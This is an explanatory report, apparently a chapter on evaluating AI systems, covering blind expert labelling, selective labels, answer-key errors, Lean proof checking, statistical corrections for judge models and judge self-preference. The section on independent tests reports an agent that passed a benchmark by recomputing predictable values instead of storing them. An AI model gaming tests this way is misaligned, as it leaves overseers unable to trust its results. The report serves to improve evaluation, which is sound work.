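Later events can reveal faults that nobody could see at the time. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 code changes by agents after developers had merged (accepted) them into their projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for these changes as for changes by people in the same projects, so if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. When merged, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as those that didn't. However, 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that wrote the change,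 so an agent that never fixed its own mistakes would leave fewer fixes on record and might look more reliable.

### Drawing and labelling the cases

When experts supply the labels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw cases at random from everything that users asked for, including requests that the system refused, abandoned or passed to a person.
2. Write the labelling rules, then have experts label the cases without seeing the system's answers.
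3. Have a second expert label a random part of the set without seeing the first expert's labels.
4. Keep both labels wherever the experts disagree, and record the reason. A third expert can settle slips, but questions with no clear answer should stay marked as unresolved.

Suppose a company's assistant receives 50,000 requests a month and is right about 80% of the time. A random sample of 400 from the log of incoming requests will usually give its accuracy to within 4 percentage points. Rare but costly cases need an extra sample. If 2% of requests concern payments above $10,000, the 400 will include only about eight. The company can label another 100 large payments, as long as it weights large payments to count for 2% of the overall score.

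Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is good advice for finding and fixing faults early. But a score on those tasks can't show how often the system fails, and the tasks can't include failures that nobody noticed.

Blind labelling costs more because producing an answer usually takes longer than checking one. But experts who see the system's answer may accept something they wouldn't have written themselves. Accepting a wrong answer always raises the measured accuracy. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong and the experts accept five of them, the measured accuracy is 85% instead of 80%.

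Seeing the automatic grades might influence a person's labels. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) tested automatic graders on 153 outputs from a data-analysis system. One person labelled all the outputs, and had seen the automatic grades during an initial pass. The answers were single numbers with a fixed tolerance, so seeing the grades probably made little difference, but labels from a second person who hadn't seen them would have shown whether it did.

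Some tasks, such as writing code or a letter, have too many good answers for experts to prepare an answer key in advance. The experts then have to see the output, but they don't need to know who produced it, and the evaluator can mix in some work by people.

Double labelling shows a limit on how accurate the answer key can be. If two experts disagree on 10% of yes/no cases, their average error rate is at least 5%, as with the two raters in the section on agreement. A perfect system would then score no more than about 95% against a typical expert's labels, and a difference between 96% and 98% would mean very little. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so frequent disagreement may be a reason to rewrite the task rather than look for better experts.

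### Outcomes that depend on the system's own decisions

Real outcomes can be misleading as ground truth when the system's decisions determine which outcomes become known, a problem called *selective labels*. Suppose a lender's system assesses 1,000 loan applications, approves 800 and rejects 200. Of the approved borrowers, 760 repay and 40 default, so the lender's records show that 95% of the loans were sound. Nobody knows how many of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the share of the system's decisions that were right could be anywhere from 76%, if all of them would have repaid, to 96%, if none would have.

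The lender could narrow that range by approving a random 20 of the 200 applications that the system wanted to reject, whereas more data of the same kind would not narrow it. If six of those 20 borrowers default, about 60 of the 200 would have defaulted, and the system was right on 760 + 60 = 820 applications, or 82%. Because the sample is so small, the true figure might be anywhere from about 79% to 86%. Lenders may prefer not to make these experimental loans because they cost money. Where letting a case through would be dangerous, experts can investigate a random sample of the blocked cases instead.

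A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the same system marks 100 of the 800 approved borrowers as risky and predicts that 20 of them will default. The lender charges those borrowers a higher interest rate, and 20 of them default. The forecast matches the outcome, but if only ten would have defaulted at the ordinary rate, the higher payments caused the other ten defaults, and the forecast was twice as high as it should have been. The lender can't detect this from repayment records alone. It would have to charge a random selection of the marked borrowers the ordinary rate and compare the two groups. Reliably distinguishing a 20% default rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 borrowers in each group.

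### Independent tests can measure the wrong thing

Even a test that the system had no part in writing can reward the wrong behaviour. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, so the program kept only the rule's starting number and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it.

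Krentsel and colleagues trace this to two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Nobody had written that a database must store whatever its users give it, because it seemed too obvious to say. The *model gap* is the difference between the test conditions and the real world, where values don't follow a rule. Both needed fixing, because a written requirement to store data would have changed nothing as long as the tests used predictable values, and random values would have blocked this shortcut but left the requirement unwritten.

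There is also an *evaluation gap*, where a check accepts something that breaks a written requirement, usually because the tests don't cover every case. In principle, a formal proof can close this gap. According to Krentsel and colleagues, nothing can certify that the other two gaps are closed, except in narrow tasks such as adding two 8-bit numbers. Extra reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements don't help much either.

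Tests can also reward an agent for doing nothing. The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a set of guidelines from 2025, pointed out this fault in agent benchmarks. It can arise when a test checks the final state of a database. If a customer requests a refund that the rules forbid, the database should end up unchanged, so an agent that never replies will pass. If 30 out of 100 tasks are like this, an agent that does nothing will score 30%.

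Running an agent that does nothing, and then a reference solution, reveals many such faults before any real system is tested. The agent should fail nearly every task, and the reference solution, an answer known to be right, should pass. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, and adds that when a leading model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

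METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provides the best evidence on the size of the gap between passing tests and doing acceptable work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects in which automated tests decide whether a fix is correct. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 fixes by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

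The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, and the raw rate was 35 points below it. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the fix broke different code or did not solve the problem. Krentsel and colleagues cite a separate audit in which 7.8% of the "correct" fixes on this benchmark failed the developers' own tests.

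METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests, which gives its study a selective-labels problem of its own. To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 such fixes, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for one of the 27. That result is reassuring, but with so few problems, the true share could be as high as 19%.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown. METR also points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that developers in real projects merge 84.3% of the pull requests from Claude, 73.5% from Codex and 43% from Devin. These rates aren't comparable with METR's because developers choose which tasks to give an agent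 and can ask for changes before they merge.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A computer can check whether every step of a mathematical argument follows from the ones before. The most widely discussed tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks each proof against the rules of logic. De Moura (2026) stresses in *Lean* that the rest of the software does not need to be trustworthy, because anyone can export a proof and check it separately.

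When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, the proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for a person to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This kind of check mostly avoids the circularity that affects judge models because, although Claude wrote the proof, the kernel applies fixed rules that don't depend on Claude's training data.

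The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. A reader still has to make sure of several other things:

- **No holes.** Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and everything built on that step then has a gap beneath it.
- **No extra assumptions.** An author can add an axiom that makes the result easy to prove.
- **No large shortcuts.** Some commands pass part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which is a much bigger piece of software to trust.
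- **The right statement.** The formal statement has to mean the same as the claim in the paper's title.

Software can search a Lean proof for holes, added axioms and compiler shortcuts. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files of an OpenAI release from August 2026 contained none of these. Only a person can confirm that the theorem statement means what was intended. Lean does not flag an error there, because it accepts a true theorem even if it is about the wrong thing. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it appears to mean.

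Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes a comparison between the written and Lean versions of an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids. In one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it established a weaker result. In another it used different reasoning. If Lean proves the intended statement using different reasoning, the statement is true, but nobody has checked the written argument.

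In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, all by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that month that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, leaving the 719 that Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians. Readers of those papers can concentrate on the statements and definitions, but somebody has to follow the argument itself in the rest. Comparing a formal statement with the claim it stands for is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is short and famous, than for a collection of several hundred results, which needs several hundred such comparisons.

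### Errors in answer keys

Answer keys written by people can also contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra initially scored nearly 90%. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that, to find out where the model had gone wrong, the researchers gave it the human solutions to compare with its own. It pointed out subtle errors in the human solutions. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, acknowledged that one of the faulty solutions was his.

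After corrections to the answer key, GPT-6-Astra had solved 49 of the 50 theoretical physics problems, which suggests that the original key was wrong on four or five of them. The remaining problem required solvers to work out a differential equation from a curve. No other model solved it either, and *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) notes that its wording was ambiguous.

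Older physics benchmarks have many more errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers on six of them and sort the apparent failures into three kinds. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a question that is sound and has a sound answer key, a *grader error* occurs when the grader marks a correct answer wrong, and a *benchmark error* is a fault in the question or the answer key. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that only 12 of the 250 answers marked wrong in total were model errors.

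One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key gave √6*P*/18, which is the same number. In a study by Zheng and Hsu, 72 of the 153 outputs agreed with the correct answer. A grader that took the last number in each output recognised only 19 of those. A better method of finding the answer in each output raised that to 62, and sending the rejected outputs to a language model raised it to 70. None of the graders accepted a wrong answer, but the system's score would have been 12%, 41% or 46% depending on which one the evaluator chose.

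Tests can also be too strict in other ways. OpenAI observes that the tests attached to a real code change are meant to check that change, so they may reject a different solution that is just as good. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after an Anthropic researcher found faults such as a grader that required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". Part of that gain came from giving the model less restrictive software to work with.

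The corrections by Ansari and colleagues also changed scores substantially. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, it rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. The two CritPt scores cover different sets of questions, because the physicists reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges and kept 54. But the model scored 82.6% on those 56 before they repaired any questions. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on all 70, twice the published 32.3%. The official solutions are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own, and the old and new scores were graded against different answer keys.

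On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Such a review can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose an answer key is wrong on ten of 100 questions and a system matches it on 85. Experts review the 15 mismatches, find that the key is wrong and the system right on eight of them, and correct the score to 93%. The key's other two errors are among the 85 matches, where the system gave the same wrong answers, so the system's true score is 91%.

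The review may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol, because its failures determined which questions were checked. If its answer matched a wrong key, nobody checked the question, and any model that answered correctly was still marked wrong. On PHYBench, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6-Sol by 39.5% to 26.5% before the review and trailed it by 87.6% to 90.2% afterwards. The main reason for the reversal is probably the new grader, which accepts equivalent formulas, but the choice of questions may have contributed.

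The chance that a system and an answer key share an error depends on the question. They can easily share one on a multiple-choice question, but two separate derivations of a complicated formula will seldom reach the same wrong result unless both draw on the same source. The solutions in *TheoPhysEval* were unpublished, so the model could not have learned their errors from the internet, and its matches with the key are good evidence that both are right. Three of the benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues reviewed use public exercises, so a model may have learned a faulty answer along with the question.

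### Settling a dispute between the system and the key

If evaluators responded to cases like these by siding with the system whenever it had a good argument, the evaluation would become circular again, since a persuasive system could rewrite its own answer key. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports researchers' warnings that AI systems flag accurate results as wrong and overlook real problems. The same article gives a good example of how to proceed. The chemist Sebastian Pios noticed that a model's predictions of boiling points kept disagreeing with a standard reference database. He assumed that the model was wrong, but he checked the original publications, whose measurements did not come from the model, and found that the errors were in the database.

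The following procedure treats the system's objection as a reason to look again, but not as evidence:

1. Save the question, the key's answer and the system's answer before anyone discusses them.
2. Have an expert who has seen neither answer solve the question afresh. If that would take too long, show the expert both answers in random order, without saying which is which.
3. Look for evidence that neither side supplied, such as a measurement, an original source or a numerical calculation.
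4. Decide whether the fault lies with the system, the grader, or the question and its key. If the evidence doesn't settle it, mark the question as unresolved.
5. Review a random sample of the questions on which the system and the key agree, in the same way.
6. Apply every correction to all the systems on the list, and publish the old and new scores with the reasons for each change.

An evaluation should report its score as a range when some questions remain unresolved. If a system answers 47 of 50 questions correctly and one incorrectly, and the other two are in dispute, its score is between 94% and 98%. Dropping the two disputed questions would give 97.9% and hide the uncertainty.

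The fifth step matters most when a related model helped to find the errors. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) tested a Gemini agent on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad after Gemini 3.1 Pro had reviewed the problems and solutions. The review found a few errors, which people confirmed, so the corrections are probably sound. But an error that looked right to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have stayed in the answer key, and the agent might well have made the same one. A physicist could check for such errors by solving a few of the unflagged problems from scratch.

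## Correcting a judge model with a small labelled sample

A judge model can mark thousands of outputs cheaply, but an evaluator can't tell how far off its score is without checking some of its verdicts against independent labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, note that evaluators typically report the share of outputs the judge passed, without a correction or margin of error. An evaluator can use a few hundred independent labels to correct the score and calculate its margin of error.

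Suppose a judge passes 8,000 of 10,000 outputs from one system. People label a separate random sample of 400 outputs from the same system without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge marks those 400 too.

| Human label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| Wrong | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| All | 318 | 82 | 400 |

Sensitivity and specificity, introduced earlier for medical tests, also apply to a judge model. This one passes 270 of the 280 correct outputs, so its sensitivity is 96.4%, and it rejects 72 of the 120 incorrect ones, so its specificity is 60%. It rarely rejects correct outputs but passes 40% of incorrect ones, much like the judges in an earlier section that relied on agents' confident closing messages.

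### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Write *t* for the true share of correct outputs, *p* for the judge's pass rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. The judge passes some correct outputs and some wrong ones, so

*p* = *t* × *Se* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *Sp*).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.964 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.564, or about 71%, so the raw score of 80% was nine points too high.

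The denominator, *Youden's J*, measures how well the judge separates correct outputs from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes wrong outputs as often as correct ones, which makes the formula undefined. Here *J* is 0.564, so a ten-point improvement in true accuracy would raise the pass rate by only 5.6 points. A system that got everything wrong would score 40%, and a perfect one would score 96%. The raw score is therefore too high for any system that is less than about 92% accurate, and too low for a better one.

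The corrected figure is uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity come from small samples. With *n* judged outputs, *m*₁ labelled correct ones and *m*₀ labelled wrong ones, its variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁]/*J*².

This gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about 65% to 76%. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from the middle term, because only 120 of the labelled outputs were wrong. Even running the judge on an unlimited number of outputs would only shrink the margin of error from 5.5 points to 5.3.

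The 400 human labels alone would have given 70%, with a margin of 4.5 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge's estimate. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. At 90%, it does so only for systems with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

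### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula ignores one useful fact, which is that 280 of the 400 labelled outputs were correct. If those outputs are a random sample of the system's work, this is already an estimate of the true rate. *Prediction-powered inference* uses it. The method takes the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs and adds the average correction that people made on the labelled ones:

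estimate = judge's pass rate on the 10,000 + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the 400,

where a correct output or a pass counts as 1 and anything else as 0. People passed 70% of the labelled outputs and the judge passed 79.5%, so the estimate is 0.800 + (0.700 − 0.795) = 0.705.

Its variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (variance of label − verdict)/*m*,

where *m* is the number of labelled outputs. Here that gives a margin of 3.7 points.

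A refinement known as PPI++ starts from the human average and adds only part of the judge's information:

estimate = human average + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − its pass rate on the labelled ones).

The evaluator chooses *λ* to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, *λ* is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, *λ* is about 0.70.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
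|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 80.0% | 79.2–80.8% |
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | 65.5–74.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70.9% | 65.4–76.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70.5% | 66.8–74.2% |
| PPI++ | 70.3% | 66.9–73.8% |

The raw score has by far the narrowest interval, and the only one that excludes all the other estimates. That interval accounts for random variation from sampling the 10,000 outputs, but not for the judge's errors.

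*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes/no verdicts, no method makes better use of the data than PPI++. Both results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the work being scored. Rogan–Gladen doesn't need that assumption, so it can still be useful after the share of correct outputs changes.

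### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, PPI++ makes the 400 labels as informative as about 660 labels without a judge. Whether a better method could save many more is the question that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, set out to answer. They prove that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than

1/(1 − *ρ*²),

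where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This limit holds however many outputs the judge marks. In the example, *ρ*² is 0.41 and the limit is 1.7.

Their main result is that a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed if its verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the system it marks, because *ρ*² is then at most 0.5.

It helps to compare such a judge with a rubber stamp. If a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time and provides no information. Other judges with the same 90% agreement do better, but not by much:

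| Judge's errors on 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right | Agreement with the truth | What 400 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all 100 wrong answers | 90% | 400 |
| Passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones | 90% | About 500 |
| Fails 100 right answers and catches every wrong one | 90% | 720 |

Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how useful a judge is, and an even worse guide to whether it ranks systems correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement could overrate one system by ten points and underrate another by ten, so its raw scores reliably order two systems only when they are more than 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so ordering them reliably would require agreement above 99%.

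In tests of real judges on two benchmarks, the gain was often far smaller than a factor of two, and exceeded it only when the best models at the time marked a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. It does leave some ways around the limit. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a judge can be more reliable than the system it marks. Judges that gave a probability instead of a pass or fail also saved somewhat more labels in the tests.

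A judge model can make a few hundred labels as informative as several hundred. This helps, but it isn't enough to show which of two closely matched versions is better. If the versions are tested on separate samples and each score has a margin of error of 3.5 points, the difference between the scores has a margin of about five points. Testing both versions on the same cases usually narrows this margin, because some cases are hard for both.

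### Repeatability and agreement with people

Many evaluators don't use labels to correct a judge. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times. Asking several times shows whether the judge's answers are repeatable, which is easy to mistake for reliability.

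In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured consistency and reliability separately. Two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
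| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. But the judges were small and old, and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well a current judge would do.

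A developer can make a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three larger judges several times on the same material and found that their verdicts often changed between runs. When choosing the better of two conversations, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. They then turned off the random sampling that makes a model's outputs vary. On a task of spotting factual errors in summaries, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an ordinary run, which is within the usual variation between runs, and 1.4 to 3.0 points lower than with a majority vote over three varied runs. Variation between runs can therefore be useful, because averaging over them removes some of the noise that a fixed setting would hide.

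#### Could consistency replace human labels?

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, propose assessing judges without any human labels. Their test, SAGE (Self-Assessing Gauge for Evaluators), gives a judge six answers to each of 650 questions and has it compare every pair in both orders. It then measures two things:

- How often the judge's preference fails to reverse when the two answers swap places.
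- How many verdicts would have to change before they formed a consistent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A contradicts itself.

These tests are harder than repeating the same question, and they track accuracy fairly well. Across thirteen models, SAGE's measures had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two human-labelled benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues argue that human labels are an unreliable standard. They cite two well-known datasets in which people agreed with one another on only 63% and 66% of comparisons. On the harder questions in the SAGE test, people were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

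The criticism of human labels is fair, and it affects both corrections. Suppose the people who labelled the 400 outputs wrongly accepted one in ten of the bad ones. The 120 outputs they marked wrong would then be 90% of the bad ones, so about 133 would be bad and the true accuracy would be 67% rather than 70%. Every corrected estimate in the table above would have the same error. But the low agreement figures concern preferences between open-ended replies, where there may be no right answer. People can label a wrong sum or a missing refund much more reliably, and comparing a second set of labels with the first will show how reliably.

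Consistency can't replace the labels, though. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both of SAGE's measures, because ranking by length never produces contradictions and doesn't depend on which answer is shown first. The evidence that SAGE tracks accuracy itself comes from benchmarks with human labels. The thirteen models also differed widely in ability, which may explain part of the link, since stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, as with forecasting. SAGE can help reject bad judges without labels, but it can't measure how many wrong outputs a judge lets through.

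### Do judges favour their own outputs?

Researchers disagree about self-preference, mostly because it is hard to separate from two other explanations for why a judge favours its own answer. The answer may be better, or the question may be too hard for the judge to tell which answer is better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first explanation by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher, by 1.22 places on average.

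As with the translation rankings, that figure slightly overstates how much a judge favours itself, because the judges that supply the baseline favour themselves too. With eight judges, a measured 1.22 places corresponds to about 1.07. The comparison also includes only judges, so it can't show whose ranking a physician would agree with.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, then checked how often each of 20 models chose its own. More capable models were no less biased, and some were more so. Having the judge compare the answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A weakness of the method is that it relies on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which pairs are equal. Human experts agreed with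 them 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

#### The objection about hard cases

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raised the second explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Studies of self-preference often measure how frequently a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is the worse one. But the judge also finds these cases hardest, so it may be guessing. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. If the judge was only guessing, it should choose the replacement just as often.

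Mostly it did. Across the experiments they repeated from four earlier papers, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The rest remained, and in one family of models it followed a clear pattern. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on general requests, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse:

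| Size of the judge | Chose its own worse answer | Extra preference compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges chose their own worse answers about half the time, as expected by chance, and showed no favouritism. The largest judge made fewer such mistakes, but about half of them came from preferring its own answer. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that greater ability doesn't remove the bias. It also suggests that the 89.6% average, which comes mostly from small and older models, may understate self-preference in current ones.

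#### The effect of a label

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and all ten judged the selections. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average, but other judges also scored the good selections highly. The researchers found no remaining self-preference after they adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

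They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, who had made each selection. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled as another language model's. On a seven-point scale, selections averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made them.

When Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors, self-preference instead fell slightly, by 0.09 places. They used the models' real names, so a judge may not have identified its own name, or may have been influenced by a rival's reputation. Hiding authorship is still sensible because it takes no extra effort and prevents the label effect, but it doesn't remove a preference based on the text.

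The three results can be reconciled. A model that has learned a wrong fact will write it in its answer and then mark it as correct when judging. That would raise the rank of its own answer in the medical study but would not affect a choice of story ingredients. Whether this is favouritism or the same mistake made twice matters little to an evaluator. Either way, the judge has a lower specificity for its own outputs than for other systems', so the evaluator has to measure specificity separately for each system.

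### What a panel of judges fixes

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. This reduces the effect of favouritism, since one judge's bias counts for only a third of the average in a panel of three. Leaving out any judge from the same family as a system under test is better still.

Panels also even out random errors, and Feng and colleagues found that using a panel improved consistency by up to 15%. The effect on accuracy depends on how good the judges are and how their votes are combined. When judges are too lenient, requiring unanimity helps much more than a majority vote. Suppose three judges each let through 40% of wrong outputs, like the one in the worked example, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would still let through 35%. Requiring all three to accept an output would cut that to 6%, but would reject about 10% of correct outputs,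 compared with 4% for a single judge.

These figures are a best case, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as the section on agreement showed. If all three judges miss the same outputs, the panel lets through 40% under either rule. An evaluator can measure the panel's actual sensitivity and specificity by treating it as a single judge on the labelled sample. The same labels can be used to compare several voting rules, although the best-scoring rule's figures will look slightly too good unless the evaluator checks them on fresh cases.

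### When a correction expires

A correction describes how one judge marked one system's outputs on one mix of tasks. It can go out of date when the judge, the system or the mix of tasks changes.

The simplest change is in the share of correct outputs. Suppose a new version of the system is only 50% accurate, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge would pass 68.2% of the outputs. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the old figures correctly gives 50%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the same 9.5 points as before and gives 58.7%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its wider margin of error.

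But the judge's error rates may change too. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers to simple look-up questions and 40% of wrong calculations, and the wrong outputs were evenly split between the two, which gives the specificity of 60%. If three-quarters of the wrong outputs are now calculations, its specificity drops to 50%. A system that is still 70% accurate would then appear to be 75% accurate after the old correction. In general, the error is

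(1 − *t*) × (fall in specificity)/*J*,

so the worse the judge, the more a small change in its behaviour distorts the result.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a correction can fail when two systems share it. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

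| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the raw error and put the wrong system well ahead, with an interval far from zero. Only PPI++ clearly identified the better system, but it exaggerated the lead.

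Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two systems were nearly level and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

An evaluator can easily miss a change of this kind with a small sample. With 120 wrong outputs from each system, old and new, an evaluator would detect a fall in specificity from 60% to 50% only about one time in three. Labelling a new random sample for each system that matters is usually more sensible than testing whether the old correction still holds.

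| What changed | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The judge | Run the new judge on the outputs that people have already labelled |
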